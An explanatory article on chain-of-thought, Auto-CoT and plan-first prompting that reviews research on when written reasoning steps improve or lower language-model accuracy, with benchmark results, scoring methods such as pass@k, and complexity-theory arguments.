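# Chain-of-thought prompting, Auto-CoT and plan-first prompting: when written reasoning steps help language models

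## The three prompting methods and how they are scored

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting has a language model write intermediate reasoning steps before its answer. Auto-CoT automates this by having the model write the solved examples that it later imitates. Plan-first prompting has the model list the steps of a solution before carrying any of them out. The alternative to all three is direct answering, in which the model writes no reasoning before its answer. Direct answering uses the least compute because its responses are the shortest, so the longer methods are worth using only if they produce better answers.

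Researchers introduced the three methods between January 2022 and May 2023, testing them on models much weaker than those of 2026. The definitions remain more useful than the original scores.

### Prompts, tokens and written steps

A prompt is the input that a person or program gives a model to guide its output. This definition comes from *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey that sorts 58 text-based prompting techniques into families. Software often builds prompts from a template, which is fixed text with a gap for each new question.

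A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and sometimes runs of spaces. Its developers choose how to split the text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. Adding tokens for runs of spaces let Codex represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens.

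Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a sequence, as *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025) explains. The model writes a response one token at a time, adding each token to the input before predicting the next. A model that answers at once has to get from the question to the answer with no text in between, but if it first writes that 7 potatoes are left, it can use the 7 when it multiplies.

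Extra length alone does not explain the benefit, at least in the models of 2022. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that two Google models, LaMDA and PaLM, improved on school mathematics problems only when they wrote meaningful steps before the answer. When the models instead wrote a row of dots, one for each character of the equation that the problem needed, they did about as well as with direct answering. They also did no better when the reasoning came after the answer, too late to influence it.

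### One problem, four prompts

A chef has to cook 15 potatoes and has already cooked 8. If each potato takes 9 minutes, how long will the rest take? Seven potatoes remain, so the answer to this arithmetic problem is 63 minutes.

A few-shot prompt includes a few worked examples, which are solved questions for the model to imitate. Papers also call these demonstrations or exemplars. A zero-shot prompt includes none. CoT prompting can take either form. Few-shot CoT uses examples whose solutions spell out their steps, while zero-shot CoT relies on an instruction alone.

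| Method | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The potato problem, then "The answer is" | 63 minutes. |
| Zero-shot CoT | The potato problem, then "Let's think step by step" | The chef has cooked 8 of 15 potatoes, so 7 are left. Each takes 9 minutes, and 7 × 9 = 63. The answer is 63. |
| Few-shot CoT | A worked example (Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3; the cans hold 6 balls, 5 + 6 = 11, so the answer is 11), usually several more, then the potato problem | There are 15 − 8 = 7 potatoes still to cook. They will take 9 × 7 = 63 minutes. The answer is 63. |
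| Plan-first prompting | The potato problem, then an instruction to make a plan and carry it out | Plan: (1) find how many potatoes remain; (2) multiply by the minutes for each. Solution: 15 − 8 = 7, and 7 × 9 = 63. The answer is 63. |

The problem comes from *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022). The few-shot response is condensed from one that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues recorded from OpenAI's GPT-3 using different worked examples. The other three responses are illustrations of the form. In the experiment, GPT-3 had got this problem wrong with zero-shot CoT. It failed again when the worked examples were near-copies of the problem with faulty solutions. That time it calculated the minutes for the 8 finished potatoes and the 7 remaining ones, added them, and answered 135. The arithmetic is correct and the steps are as neatly set out as those in the correct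 response, but the answer is the time for all 15 potatoes instead of the remaining 7.

Direct-answering prompts can also include examples, which show only questions and answers. Wei and colleagues compared CoT prompting with this version. A comparison of "CoT against direct answering" may therefore use examples in both prompts, only one or neither.

### Where the methods came from

Wei and colleagues at Google introduced few-shot CoT prompting in January 2022. They wrote one set of eight worked examples by hand and used it for most of their arithmetic tests. Later papers call this version manual CoT.

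Zero-shot CoT, which Kojima, Gu and colleagues presented in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), drops the examples and adds "Let's think step by step" after the question. They used the same sentence for arithmetic, commonsense questions and logic puzzles.

Auto-CoT followed in October 2022 and combines the two. Manual CoT did better than zero-shot CoT in the experiments of the time, but someone had to choose suitable questions for each kind of task and write out the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues automated both jobs. Their program groups a task's questions by similarity, takes one from each group, and has the model write the reasoning with the zero-shot instruction. The result is an ordinary few-shot prompt, though nobody may have checked that its solutions are right.

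Two plan-first methods appeared in 2023. In March, *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposed self-planning, a programming method in which the model first writes a short numbered plan and then, in a second call, writes the program. In May, *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name, which needs no worked examples. It replaces the instruction by Kojima and colleagues with a longer one that begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem" and then asks the model to carry out the plan step by step.

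"Self-Plan" is a loose label for a family of methods, though people sometimes use it as if it named only one. Here it covers self-planning for code, Plan-and-Solve, and close relatives such as least-to-most prompting. In least-to-most prompting, the model divides a problem into smaller ones and solves them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. "Plan-first prompting" is the clearer name for the family. "Decomposition" is the general word for dividing a problem into subtasks, whether the model solves them in one response or in separate calls.

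Planning and chain of thought also overlap. Wang and colleagues present Plan-and-Solve as a new kind of zero-shot CoT prompting. Schulhoff and colleagues classify it as decomposition and put CoT and Auto-CoT in a separate family, "thought generation", though they acknowledge that a chain of thought often breaks a problem into parts too. In the potato example, both responses contain the same sums, but the plan-first response outlines the steps before any of the sums. An experiment that finds planning better than CoT has usually compared two kinds of written reasoning, so it provides little evidence about whether the task needed written reasoning at all.

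Comparisons between these prompting methods mean something different for later reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, even when the prompt doesn't request it. The papers above used GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM and Codex, which were not reasoning models. Adding "Let's think step by step" could make them write reasoning they would otherwise have omitted. With a reasoning model, the same instruction may be redundant, and a prompt for "direct answering" may only keep the reasoning out of the visible response.

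### How often developers use them

Most prompts in real software use none of these methods. The best evidence comes from *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026), which collected 57,640 distinct prompts from Python code on GitHub and used a language model to label the techniques in each. A prompt can have several labels, and the figures here are shares of all labels, not of prompts. Giving the model a role, such as "expert doctor", made up over 45% of labels, and requests for machine-readable output came second with 12.9%.

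Decomposition ranked third, but almost entirely in a form that researchers seldom test. In 10.34% of the labels, the developer had already divided the task and listed the steps in the prompt. In only 0.56% did the prompt leave the division to the model, which is what plan-first prompting means. Requests to reason before answering ranked lower, even though placing a "reasoning" field before the answer field in the output format was enough to count.

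The collection covers only prompts built into Python programs, and it leaves out conversations and closed commercial code. Requests for written steps are also uncommon in developers' own prompts to ChatGPT. *Do Prompt Patterns Affect Code Quality?* (2025) counted 10,034 plain zero-shot prompts and 713 that used zero-shot CoT, a ratio of about fourteen to one, along with 576 that included a few worked examples. Neither count shows whether the developers were right to leave the steps out.

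### Benchmarks and accuracy

To compare methods, researchers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers or tests. Five come up repeatedly:

- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics word problems by human writers, with 1,319 in the test set and a number as the answer to each.
- CommonsenseQA: multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge. One asks where Sammy should go to find people, and offers a race track, a desert and populated areas among its five options.
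- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school topics to law and medicine.
- HumanEval: 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a description of a function and, on average, 7.7 tests that the finished function must pass.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems): short Python tasks from crowd workers. Jiang and colleagues used a hand-checked subset of 427, with three tests for each.

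For the first three, the measure is accuracy, the share of questions on which the final answer is right. A program marks the answers, so it has to find each one inside a paragraph of reasoning. Kojima and colleagues used two calls to the model for this. The first produced the reasoning. The second fed the question and the reasoning back to the model with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the program took the first number in the reply. If the reply was "probably 375 and 376", the program recorded 375.

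The wording of that closing phrase can change which method scores higher. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-3 scored 12.7% without written reasoning and 54.8% with zero-shot CoT when the closing phrase was fitted to the answer format. With a plain "The answer is", it scored 54.3% without written reasoning and 52.3% with zero-shot CoT. Guessing gives about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the 12.7% probably comes more from replies that the program could not read as yes or no than from a lack of knowledge. On GSM8K, the same change moved neither method's score by more than about 2 points, and zero-shot CoT stayed far ahead.

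Accuracy also measures only the final answer, not the steps leading to it. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K responses and found sound reasoning in all but two, which had reached the right number by coincidence. Wrong responses all score zero, but 46% of the 50 they examined were almost right, with only a calculator-type error or one missing step. The rest contained an important misunderstanding or were incoherent.

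### Scoring programs with pass@1

Two correct programs can look nothing alike, so for HumanEval and MBPP researchers run the code. Pass@1 is the share of problems for which the first program the model generates passes all the tests. It belongs to a family of measures, pass@k, in which a problem counts as solved if at least one of k programs passes. Simply generating k programs and looking gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number n for each problem, counted the c programs that passed, and calculated

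pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k contains no correct program. Suppose that 3 of 10 programs pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%, which is just c/n. For k = 5 it gives 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The value of k therefore matters a great deal. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem and 70.2% with a hundred, and a reader should never set a pass@1 beside a pass@100.

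Code can pass a handful of tests and still be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) tested models on a stricter version of HumanEval, and pass@1 fell by as much as 19.3%.

Papers also differ in whether they state a gain in percentage points or as a relative improvement. A rise from 50% to 54% is 4 percentage points, but a relative improvement of 8%. Jiang and colleagues report that self-planning raised pass@1 by up to 25.4% over direct answering. That figure is relative, so from a starting score of 40% it would mean a rise of about 10 points. The same gain also represents fewer problems on a smaller benchmark. One problem is worth 0.6 of a point on HumanEval and less than 0.1 on GSM8K, so a 2-point lead on HumanEval is a difference of about three problems.

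## Judging whether a task gains from written steps

Written steps help most when a task involves a chain of intermediate results, each depending on the one before. Examples include arithmetic, formal logic and tracking something that changes repeatedly. Most questions about facts or common sense don't involve such a chain, and written steps usually help little with them.

### A fixed amount of serial work per token

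Most language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. The model goes through the stack once for each token it writes. A layer can process many tokens in parallel, but it uses only the output of the layer below. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a single pass has 32 stages, each building on the results of the one before. A longer prompt adds tokens to process in parallel but no extra stages.

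Written steps get around this limit. A response of 200 tokens takes 200 passes, each able to use what the earlier ones wrote.

Imagine a coin that starts heads up and passes along a line of 100 people. Each person either turns it over or leaves it alone. A model that writes steps can track the coin like this:

> Start: heads. Ana turns it over: tails. Ben leaves it: tails. Carla turns it over: heads. Dev turns it over: tails.

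Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one person's action, so the hundredth is no harder to work out than the first. A model that answers directly has to combine all 100 actions before it writes anything.

The coin task does allow a shortcut, because the answer depends only on whether the number of turns is odd or even. Their order does not matter, so a model could in principle count them in parallel. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single pass as a circuit of fixed depth. Such a circuit can count as long as the model's numerical precision grows slightly with the length of the input.

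If the coin is replaced with a twelve-sided die that each person rotates, the die can end up in any of 60 positions. Counting is no longer enough, because the same rotations in a different order usually lead to a different position. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a model that answers directly does no better than guessing once the list of rotations is long enough.

### What the theorems prove

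Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve either task directly at every input length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in that length. A transformer of constant size can solve both tasks if it writes out the steps, and five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations.

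The negative result assumes that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which theorists widely believed but had not proved when the paper appeared. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their gates can count. NC¹ is the class that circuits can solve if their depth can grow slowly with the length of the input.

How many steps does a transformer need? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that

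TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

Here n is the length of the input and t(n) is the number of tokens that the model writes before its answer. CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens. The left side means that a transformer with t(n) written steps can solve any problem that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can solve in t(n) steps. The right side means that the transformer cannot solve problems that need much more memory than its written text provides.

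| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best; still not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Proportional to n | Any puzzle that tracks a fixed number of states, including the coin and the die |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

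The amount of writing therefore has to grow with the problem. He and colleagues saw this when they trained small transformers on the mathematical equivalent of the die puzzle. Models that wrote down the position after every rotation were always right, while those that skipped some positions did no better than guessing.

These theorems concern what a transformer could do with the right parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their positive results do not show that a model can learn to use its steps well. The proofs also assume a small change to the standard design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that lets a model look back at earlier tokens. Feng and colleagues trained small models, which learned the tasks with written steps but mostly stayed below 60% accuracy without them. However, the arithmetic models could handle problems only slightly longer than those they had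 trained on, going from 15 numbers to 18, according to *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024).

The theorems also can't show whether a particular model needs written steps for an eight-step problem, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that a prompt would have to be about 10^(10^34) tokens long before a related theorem began to apply to Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The theory explains why written steps help, but it takes an experiment to find the point where a real model starts to need them.

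### Removing the steps from trained models

He and colleagues ran such experiments on models of several sizes. Their small transformers solved the die puzzle perfectly for up to 128 rotations when they wrote out each position. When the researchers replaced the written positions with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained to answer directly could handle short lists, and adding layers let them handle longer ones. Accuracy fell sharply at 16 rotations with two layers and at 64 with four, while a model with eight layers still got 88.6% right at 64.

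Large models did worse at the puzzle than these purpose-built ones. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, solved 62% of problems with four rotations and 29% with eight when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it never solved more than 3%. It did just as badly without reasoning on a version that can be solved by counting alone, so a model may not have learned a shortcut even when one exists. Asking for the steps is therefore safer for the coin puzzle too.

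The same researchers also removed the reasoning from four models working on mathematics problems. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder contest, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. The models still answered between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, and the largest model scored highest. These reasoning models had learned to rely on their written reasoning, so the results may overstate how much accuracy an ordinary model would lose if prompted to answer directly.

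### Symbolic tasks and other tasks

Few real tasks have a known circuit depth, so a rougher distinction is easier to apply. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested one on a wide range of tasks in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*. They call a task symbolic if it fits a "natural, well agreed-upon" formal system, such as arithmetic, logic or a programming language. Multiplying 12 by 4 is therefore symbolic. One CommonsenseQA question asks where along a river an upright cup would fill with water in fine weather. This isn't symbolic because, although someone could build a physical simulation to answer it, there is no agreed way to do so.

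Many tasks combine formal reasoning with common sense. MuSR, a set of long story puzzles, includes murder mysteries in which the murderer is the character with a motive, the means and an opportunity. That rule is formal, but deciding whether a character had a motive takes common sense.

Sprague and colleagues first searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared CoT prompting with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. If a paper included several prompts of either kind, they used the best one. CoT prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Across the other categories, the average score was 56.8 with CoT prompting and 56.1 without.

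They then ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama. The table gives average accuracy in percent for prompts without worked examples.

| Category | Examples | Direct answering | CoT prompting | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard, FOLIO | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
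| Knowledge | MMLU, ARC | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | MuSR, law-school admission questions | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

Adding worked examples made little difference to which datasets gained.

Results varied widely around the averages. With written steps, GPT-4o mini's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 24.3% to 69.6%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions that the researchers also class as mathematical, every model scored between 18% and 29% with either prompt. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so the task was too hard for the models even with written steps. In the soft-reasoning category, GPT-4o gained 22 points on MuSR stories about the location of objects, which require keeping track of who moved what.

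Some of the gain on knowledge questions probably comes from formatting rather than reasoning. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o mini scored 82.6% with direct answering and 93.3% with CoT prompting. The marking program could not read 10% of the direct answers, but it could read all of the CoT ones. If it counted unreadable answers as wrong, formatting accounts for nearly the whole difference.

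### The equals sign and the exceptions

MMLU mixes calculation with recall, so Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature that would identify the questions that gained from chain-of-thought prompting. They trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and responses, but checking for an equals sign worked as well. As much as 95% of the MMLU gain came from questions where "=" appeared in the question or the model's output.

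The words "as much as" are important because the share varies widely between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, questions with an equals sign made up about a tenth of MMLU and accounted for 94% of the gain, but the whole gain was only 1.9 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 53%. Llama 2 7B, the weakest model, gained 6 points, and just 10% of that came from questions with an equals sign. The finding describes some of the stronger models well but should not serve as a general rule for MMLU. Applying it also requires a trial run, because the equals sign often appears only in the model's response.

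Sprague and colleagues also examined the largest gains that the published papers reported outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks. Several turned out to involve symbolic work under another label:

- BIG-Bench Hard, the dataset with the largest gain, consists mostly of algorithmic, arithmetic and logical puzzles. In one, the model follows walking directions, which comes down to counting steps.
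- The "moral scenarios" in MMLU ask for two separate judgments in a single answer, so the model has to combine two results.
- A legal dataset, which the researchers had filed under reading comprehension, requires substantial argument.

Some results fit less well. CoT prompting also helped in one study where models rated dialogues and in another where they stated how confident they were. It brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, even though those questions require the model to link several facts. Linking two or three facts may be easy enough for a model to do without writing anything down.

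### Making a plan and carrying it out

A written solution to a mathematics problem sets up the calculation and then performs it. Sprague and colleagues tried to find out which of these steps produces the gain from written reasoning.

One of their problems concerns an event where Courtney said there were 48 people, but Kelly said that this overstated the number by 20%. How many people were there, if Kelly was right? The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. For mathematics, the researchers defined a plan as a short Python program. For logic, it was a set of formal statements. They compared five conditions:

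| Condition | What the model writes | Who works out the result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The answer | The model, at once |
| CoT prompting | Reasoning in words, then the answer | The model, step by step |
| Plan, then direct answer | A program, then the answer | The model, at once |
| Plan, then CoT | A program, then a step-by-step run through it | The model, step by step |
| Plan, then tool | A program | A Python interpreter, or the theorem prover Z3 for logic |

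The tests covered GSM8K, GSM8K-Hard (a version with larger numbers), and two logic datasets, FOLIO and ContextHub. For many models and datasets, writing the plan and then answering immediately gave less than half of the benefit. Models had to work through the steps to get strong results, especially in mathematics. Giving the plan to the external solver worked even better in most cases, even though a program that failed to run counted as wrong in mathematics and as a random guess in logic.

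GSM8K-Hard shows roughly how large the execution problem is. It replaces numbers in GSM8K with larger ones and leaves the problems otherwise almost the same, so the plan should be no harder to make. In the tests without worked examples, GPT-4o with CoT prompting scored 95.8% on GSM8K and 60.3% on GSM8K-Hard. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 85.6% to 46.6%. Some of the drop could come from models having seen GSM8K during training, but a Python interpreter would have handled the larger numbers correctly.

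These plans were programs that a computer could run. Plans in ordinary language may work differently, and Sprague and colleagues tested them only on BiGGen Bench, where models write free-form responses and another model grades them. Asking for a plan first raised the share of good responses from 79.3% to 91.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but lowered it from 69.9% to 46.2% for Qwen 2 7B.

### Objections and later tests

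CoT prompting uses far more computation than direct answering, and Sprague and colleagues did not control for this difference. They acknowledge this and suggest that a fair test might spend the same computation on several direct prompts and combine the answers. That could plausibly cancel a gain of 0.7 points, but it is unlikely to match the gain on GSM8K, where CoT raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 18.5% to 85.4%. Extra tokens alone don't explain such large gains either, since filler of the same length did not help the models that He and colleagues tested.

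The models date from 2024 and earlier, so the direct scores in particular may not apply to newer ones. Later work has repeated the pattern, though still on fairly old models. Kurtulush tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B on five benchmarks, and registered the predictions publicly after seeing only two of the results. CoT prompting added 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH, but only 0 to 4.6 on MMLU and ARC. Kurtulush had predicted that the steps would lower MMLU scores, but they did not. They did lower Qwen-2.5-7B's score on the programming problems in HumanEval, by 28.7 points.

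Kurtulush also sorted the GSM8K questions by the number of calculations in their solutions. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B, in percent:

| Calculations | Questions | Direct answering | CoT prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2 | 97.9 |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8 | 94.8 |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0 | 91.5 |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1 | 92.9 |

Accuracy with direct answering drops as problems require more calculations, while accuracy with CoT prompting hardly changes, as the serial-computation argument predicts. However, the last row contains only 14 questions. The first row also shows a gain of 44 points on problems with a single calculation, so counting calculations must miss some of the work, such as turning the story into a sum or carrying digits.

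The gap between CoT and direct answering stayed at 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the questions, so memorised answers don't explain the pattern. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the steps themselves and how much from the extra computation, because direct answers on GSM8K were limited to 32 tokens and CoT responses to 2,048. The small gains on MMLU and ARC are also hard to interpret. Direct answering already scored up to 94.5% on ARC, which left little room for improvement, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training.

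A chain of steps helps only if the model is good at the individual steps. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) derived an upper limit on a model's error when its prompt includes worked examples with written steps. The limit is a sum with one term for each step, and each term is small if the model learned that kind of step well in training and the examples make clear what the step is. Dividing a task into unfamiliar steps may therefore not help.

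### Checks to run on a new task

The first three checks need only a few sample questions. The rest need a set of questions with known answers.

1. Try to write the task as a formula, a set of logical rules or a short program. If two people who know the subject would write roughly the same thing, the task is symbolic and CoT prompting is likely to help. If they would disagree about how to begin, expect a small gain or none.

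2. If a program can do the work, have the model write the program and run it. In the experiments by Sprague and colleagues this usually beat asking the model to do the calculation itself.

3. Solve a few typical questions by hand and count how many results depend on an earlier result. Looking up five separate facts takes five steps, but none of them has to wait for another. Five successive changes to a bank balance do form a chain.

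4. Run both prompts on the same questions, and read some of the responses. Make sure that the direct prompt really produces an immediate answer and that the marking program can read both formats. A reasoning model may work through the problem out of sight whichever prompt it gets.

5. Look at the direct score before the difference. At 95% there is little left to gain. A score near the guessing rate with both prompts suggests that the task is too hard for the model, or that something is wrong with the marking.

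6. Count the questions that only one method got right. On 800 MMLU questions, Qwen-2.5-7B got 80 right only with CoT prompting and 44 right only with direct answering, a net gain of 36 questions, or 4.5 points. Kurtulush found that chance alone would rarely produce so uneven a split. On ARC the counts were 39 and 39. With a sample of 50 questions, a gain of 4.5 points would be about two questions, too few to show anything.

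7. Split the results by the number of dependent steps, or by whether the response contains a calculation. If the gain comes almost entirely from one group, use CoT prompting for that group and direct answering for the rest. An equals sign in the question is a cheap way to sort them, though it will miss word problems in which the calculation appears only in the response.

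## Recognising tasks where written steps lower accuracy

Written steps can make a model's answers less accurate, most clearly when the model has to infer a hidden rule from examples or when the task depends on details that are hard to describe in words. Earlier drops, such as GPT-3's on CommonsenseQA in 2022 and Qwen-2.5-7B's on the programming problems in HumanEval, were isolated cases and were of little help in predicting which other tasks would be affected.

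### Useless, costly and harmful steps

People use the word "overthinking" for three different outcomes, and only one of them is a loss of accuracy.

Written steps don't affect accuracy if the model would give the same answers without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates how much each written step changes the likely outcome. When the researchers put a hint about the answer into questions for Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, most of its responses contained no step that made a real difference, because the hint had in effect settled the answer before the reasoning began.

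If responses get longer but the score stays the same, the written steps add computation without improving accuracy. Individual answers may still change, as they did in Kurtulush's test on ARC, where the gains and losses cancelled out. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models sometimes write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, with marginal improvement.

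Steps do harm if they turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

### Tasks where deliberation makes people worse

Psychologists have found tasks that people do worse after deliberating or explaining their thoughts. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six of these tasks to see whether CoT prompting would hurt models too. Three of them showed clear harm:

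- Hidden grammars: the prompt gives 15 strings of letters that follow an unstated grammar, and the model decides whether a new string follows it. Half of the new strings break the grammar by one letter.
- Faces: the model sees a face and picks the same person from five other pictures. Everyone shown has the same described hair, eye colour, age group and so on, so a description in words can't tell them apart.
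- Vehicles with exceptions: the model sorts ten vehicles into two groups, gets feedback, and repeats the list until it makes no mistakes or has tried 15 times. One feature predicts the group 80% of the time, but each vehicle also has a unique colour that identifies it.

The table shows results with direct answering, then with CoT prompting. The first two columns give accuracy in percent, and the last gives the average number of passes through the list, where fewer is better.

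| Model | Grammars | Faces | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 → 64.4 | 64.0 → 51.2 | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 → 62.7 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 → 67.7 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 → 62.0 | 66.0 → 54.6 | Not tested |

When labelling the vehicles, GPT-4o with CoT prompting stopped improving at about eight correct out of ten, the same accuracy the 80% rule would give on its own, even though the feedback in its prompt already contained every correct label.

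The largest drop in accuracy that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, compares two different models. On 440 grammar problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered directly, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7%. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points when it wrote out steps is better evidence of the steps' effect.

The parallel with people failed on the other three tasks:

- People get worse at spotting a contradiction after explaining how both statements could be true. CoT prompting instead raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements, although Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 73.2% to 68.2%.
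- People judge how far a cup of water can tilt better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. The models did about equally badly with either prompt, scoring between 31% and 42%.
- People who deliberate over many facts about four apartments, relying on memory, choose worse. The models had all the facts in the prompt, and when one apartment was clearly the best, CoT prompting raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%.

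Human difficulty is therefore a useful hint only if its cause also applies to the model. Limited working memory does not apply, because the prompt remains available to the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the three tasks for models may instead have removed whatever makes them hard for people.

### Working out a rule from examples

Tasks with a hidden rule are also an important exception to the advice that symbolic tasks benefit from CoT prompting. For example, a prompt might show that the list 4, 9, 2 becomes 9 and that 7, 1, 3 becomes 7, then ask about 5, 6, 8. The rule, "keep the largest number", would fit in one line of code, but the model has to discover it first.

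Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine datasets of this kind, including grid puzzles, invented languages and lists of numbers. Accuracy averaged roughly 30% with direct answering and 25% with CoT prompting, a gap of 5.1 points. The relative advantage of direct answering was much larger on symbolic puzzles (42%) than on text (10%). On the two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of examples, the gap widened with more examples. The examples contained only inputs and outputs, so the experiment doesn't cover few-shot CoT prompts that spell out the reasoning.

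Reasoning models did no better overall. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, scored 26.5% by answering directly, with about a thirteenth as many tokens. DeepSeek-R1's longer reasoning therefore used more tokens but did not lower accuracy. Two other reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, scored below all four ordinary models in the comparison.

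In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), Jin, Zhang and colleagues asked eight models to state the rules of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games after seeing only short records of play. Most models identified more than 90% of the standard rules. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the reasoning models stayed below 25%. Reasoning may not account for the whole gap, because the comparison is between different models and the version of DeepSeek-R1 tested was far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

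### Palindromes, beliefs and arguments

Many newer models have a thinking mode, which makes them reason at length before answering. Testing the same model with this mode on and off shows the effect of reasoning more clearly than testing two separate models.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) did this with tasks about the letters in a string. Qwen3.6-27B was asked whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome, which reads the same backwards. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

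| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| 1 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 88.6 |

Thinking raised accuracy when the prompt had no examples but lowered it when examples were included. With four examples, the model recognised 90.8% of the palindromes with thinking off and 77.3% with it on, while accuracy on the other strings hardly changed. The published figures imply that the model classified 55 strings correctly only with thinking off and 2 only with it on.

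The result doesn't extend to letter tasks in general. With four examples, thinking raised the same model's accuracy at counting characters from 98% to 100%. Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google, scored almost the same in both modes on palindromes and three other letter tasks. Larni and colleagues tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and they point out that the two modes also differ in prompt templates and length limits.

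Results on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, are more mixed. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones from the same families. The reasoning models scored higher in every comparison on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, and lower in every comparison on ToMATO, which uses conversations. On HiToM, which includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks, they scored higher in two of five comparisons.

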